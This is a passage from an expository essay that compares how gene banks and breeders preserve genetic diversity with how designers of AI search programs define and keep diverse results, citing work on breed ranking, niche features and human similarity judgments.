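Fresh images lower the average appeal by about 8%, and dividing by share lowers it by about 15%. The loss would be larger if the other kinds were much worse. It may not be permanent, because variety can lead to better results later, as in Robertson's theory when a breeder keeps more parents. A company that needs a good product this month may still decide not to accept the loss.

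Someone also has to decide which differences are worth keeping. Oldenbroek and Windig describe two ways of ranking breeds for a gene bank. The first considers only how genetically distant a breed is from the others. The second also counts the variation within the breed, so it ranks a very inbred but unusual breed lower. They also report that the more strongly a gene bank favours one allele, the less diversity it stores in the rest of the genome.

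Designers of AI searches face the same choice when they define a niche. Features that a computer measures easily may mean little to people, as with the grey patterns that raised the diversity scores in Earle and colleagues' archives. Asking people which results look alike, as Ding and colleagues did, avoids this problem but misses differences that people don't notice, just as American farmers would not have thought to sort their maize by its cytoplasm.

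Cheap storage lets developers put off part of this decision. A gene bank has to choose which animals to sample, but a search program can often save every result, and developers can re-sort the results when someone thinks of a better measure. People would still need time to look through them.
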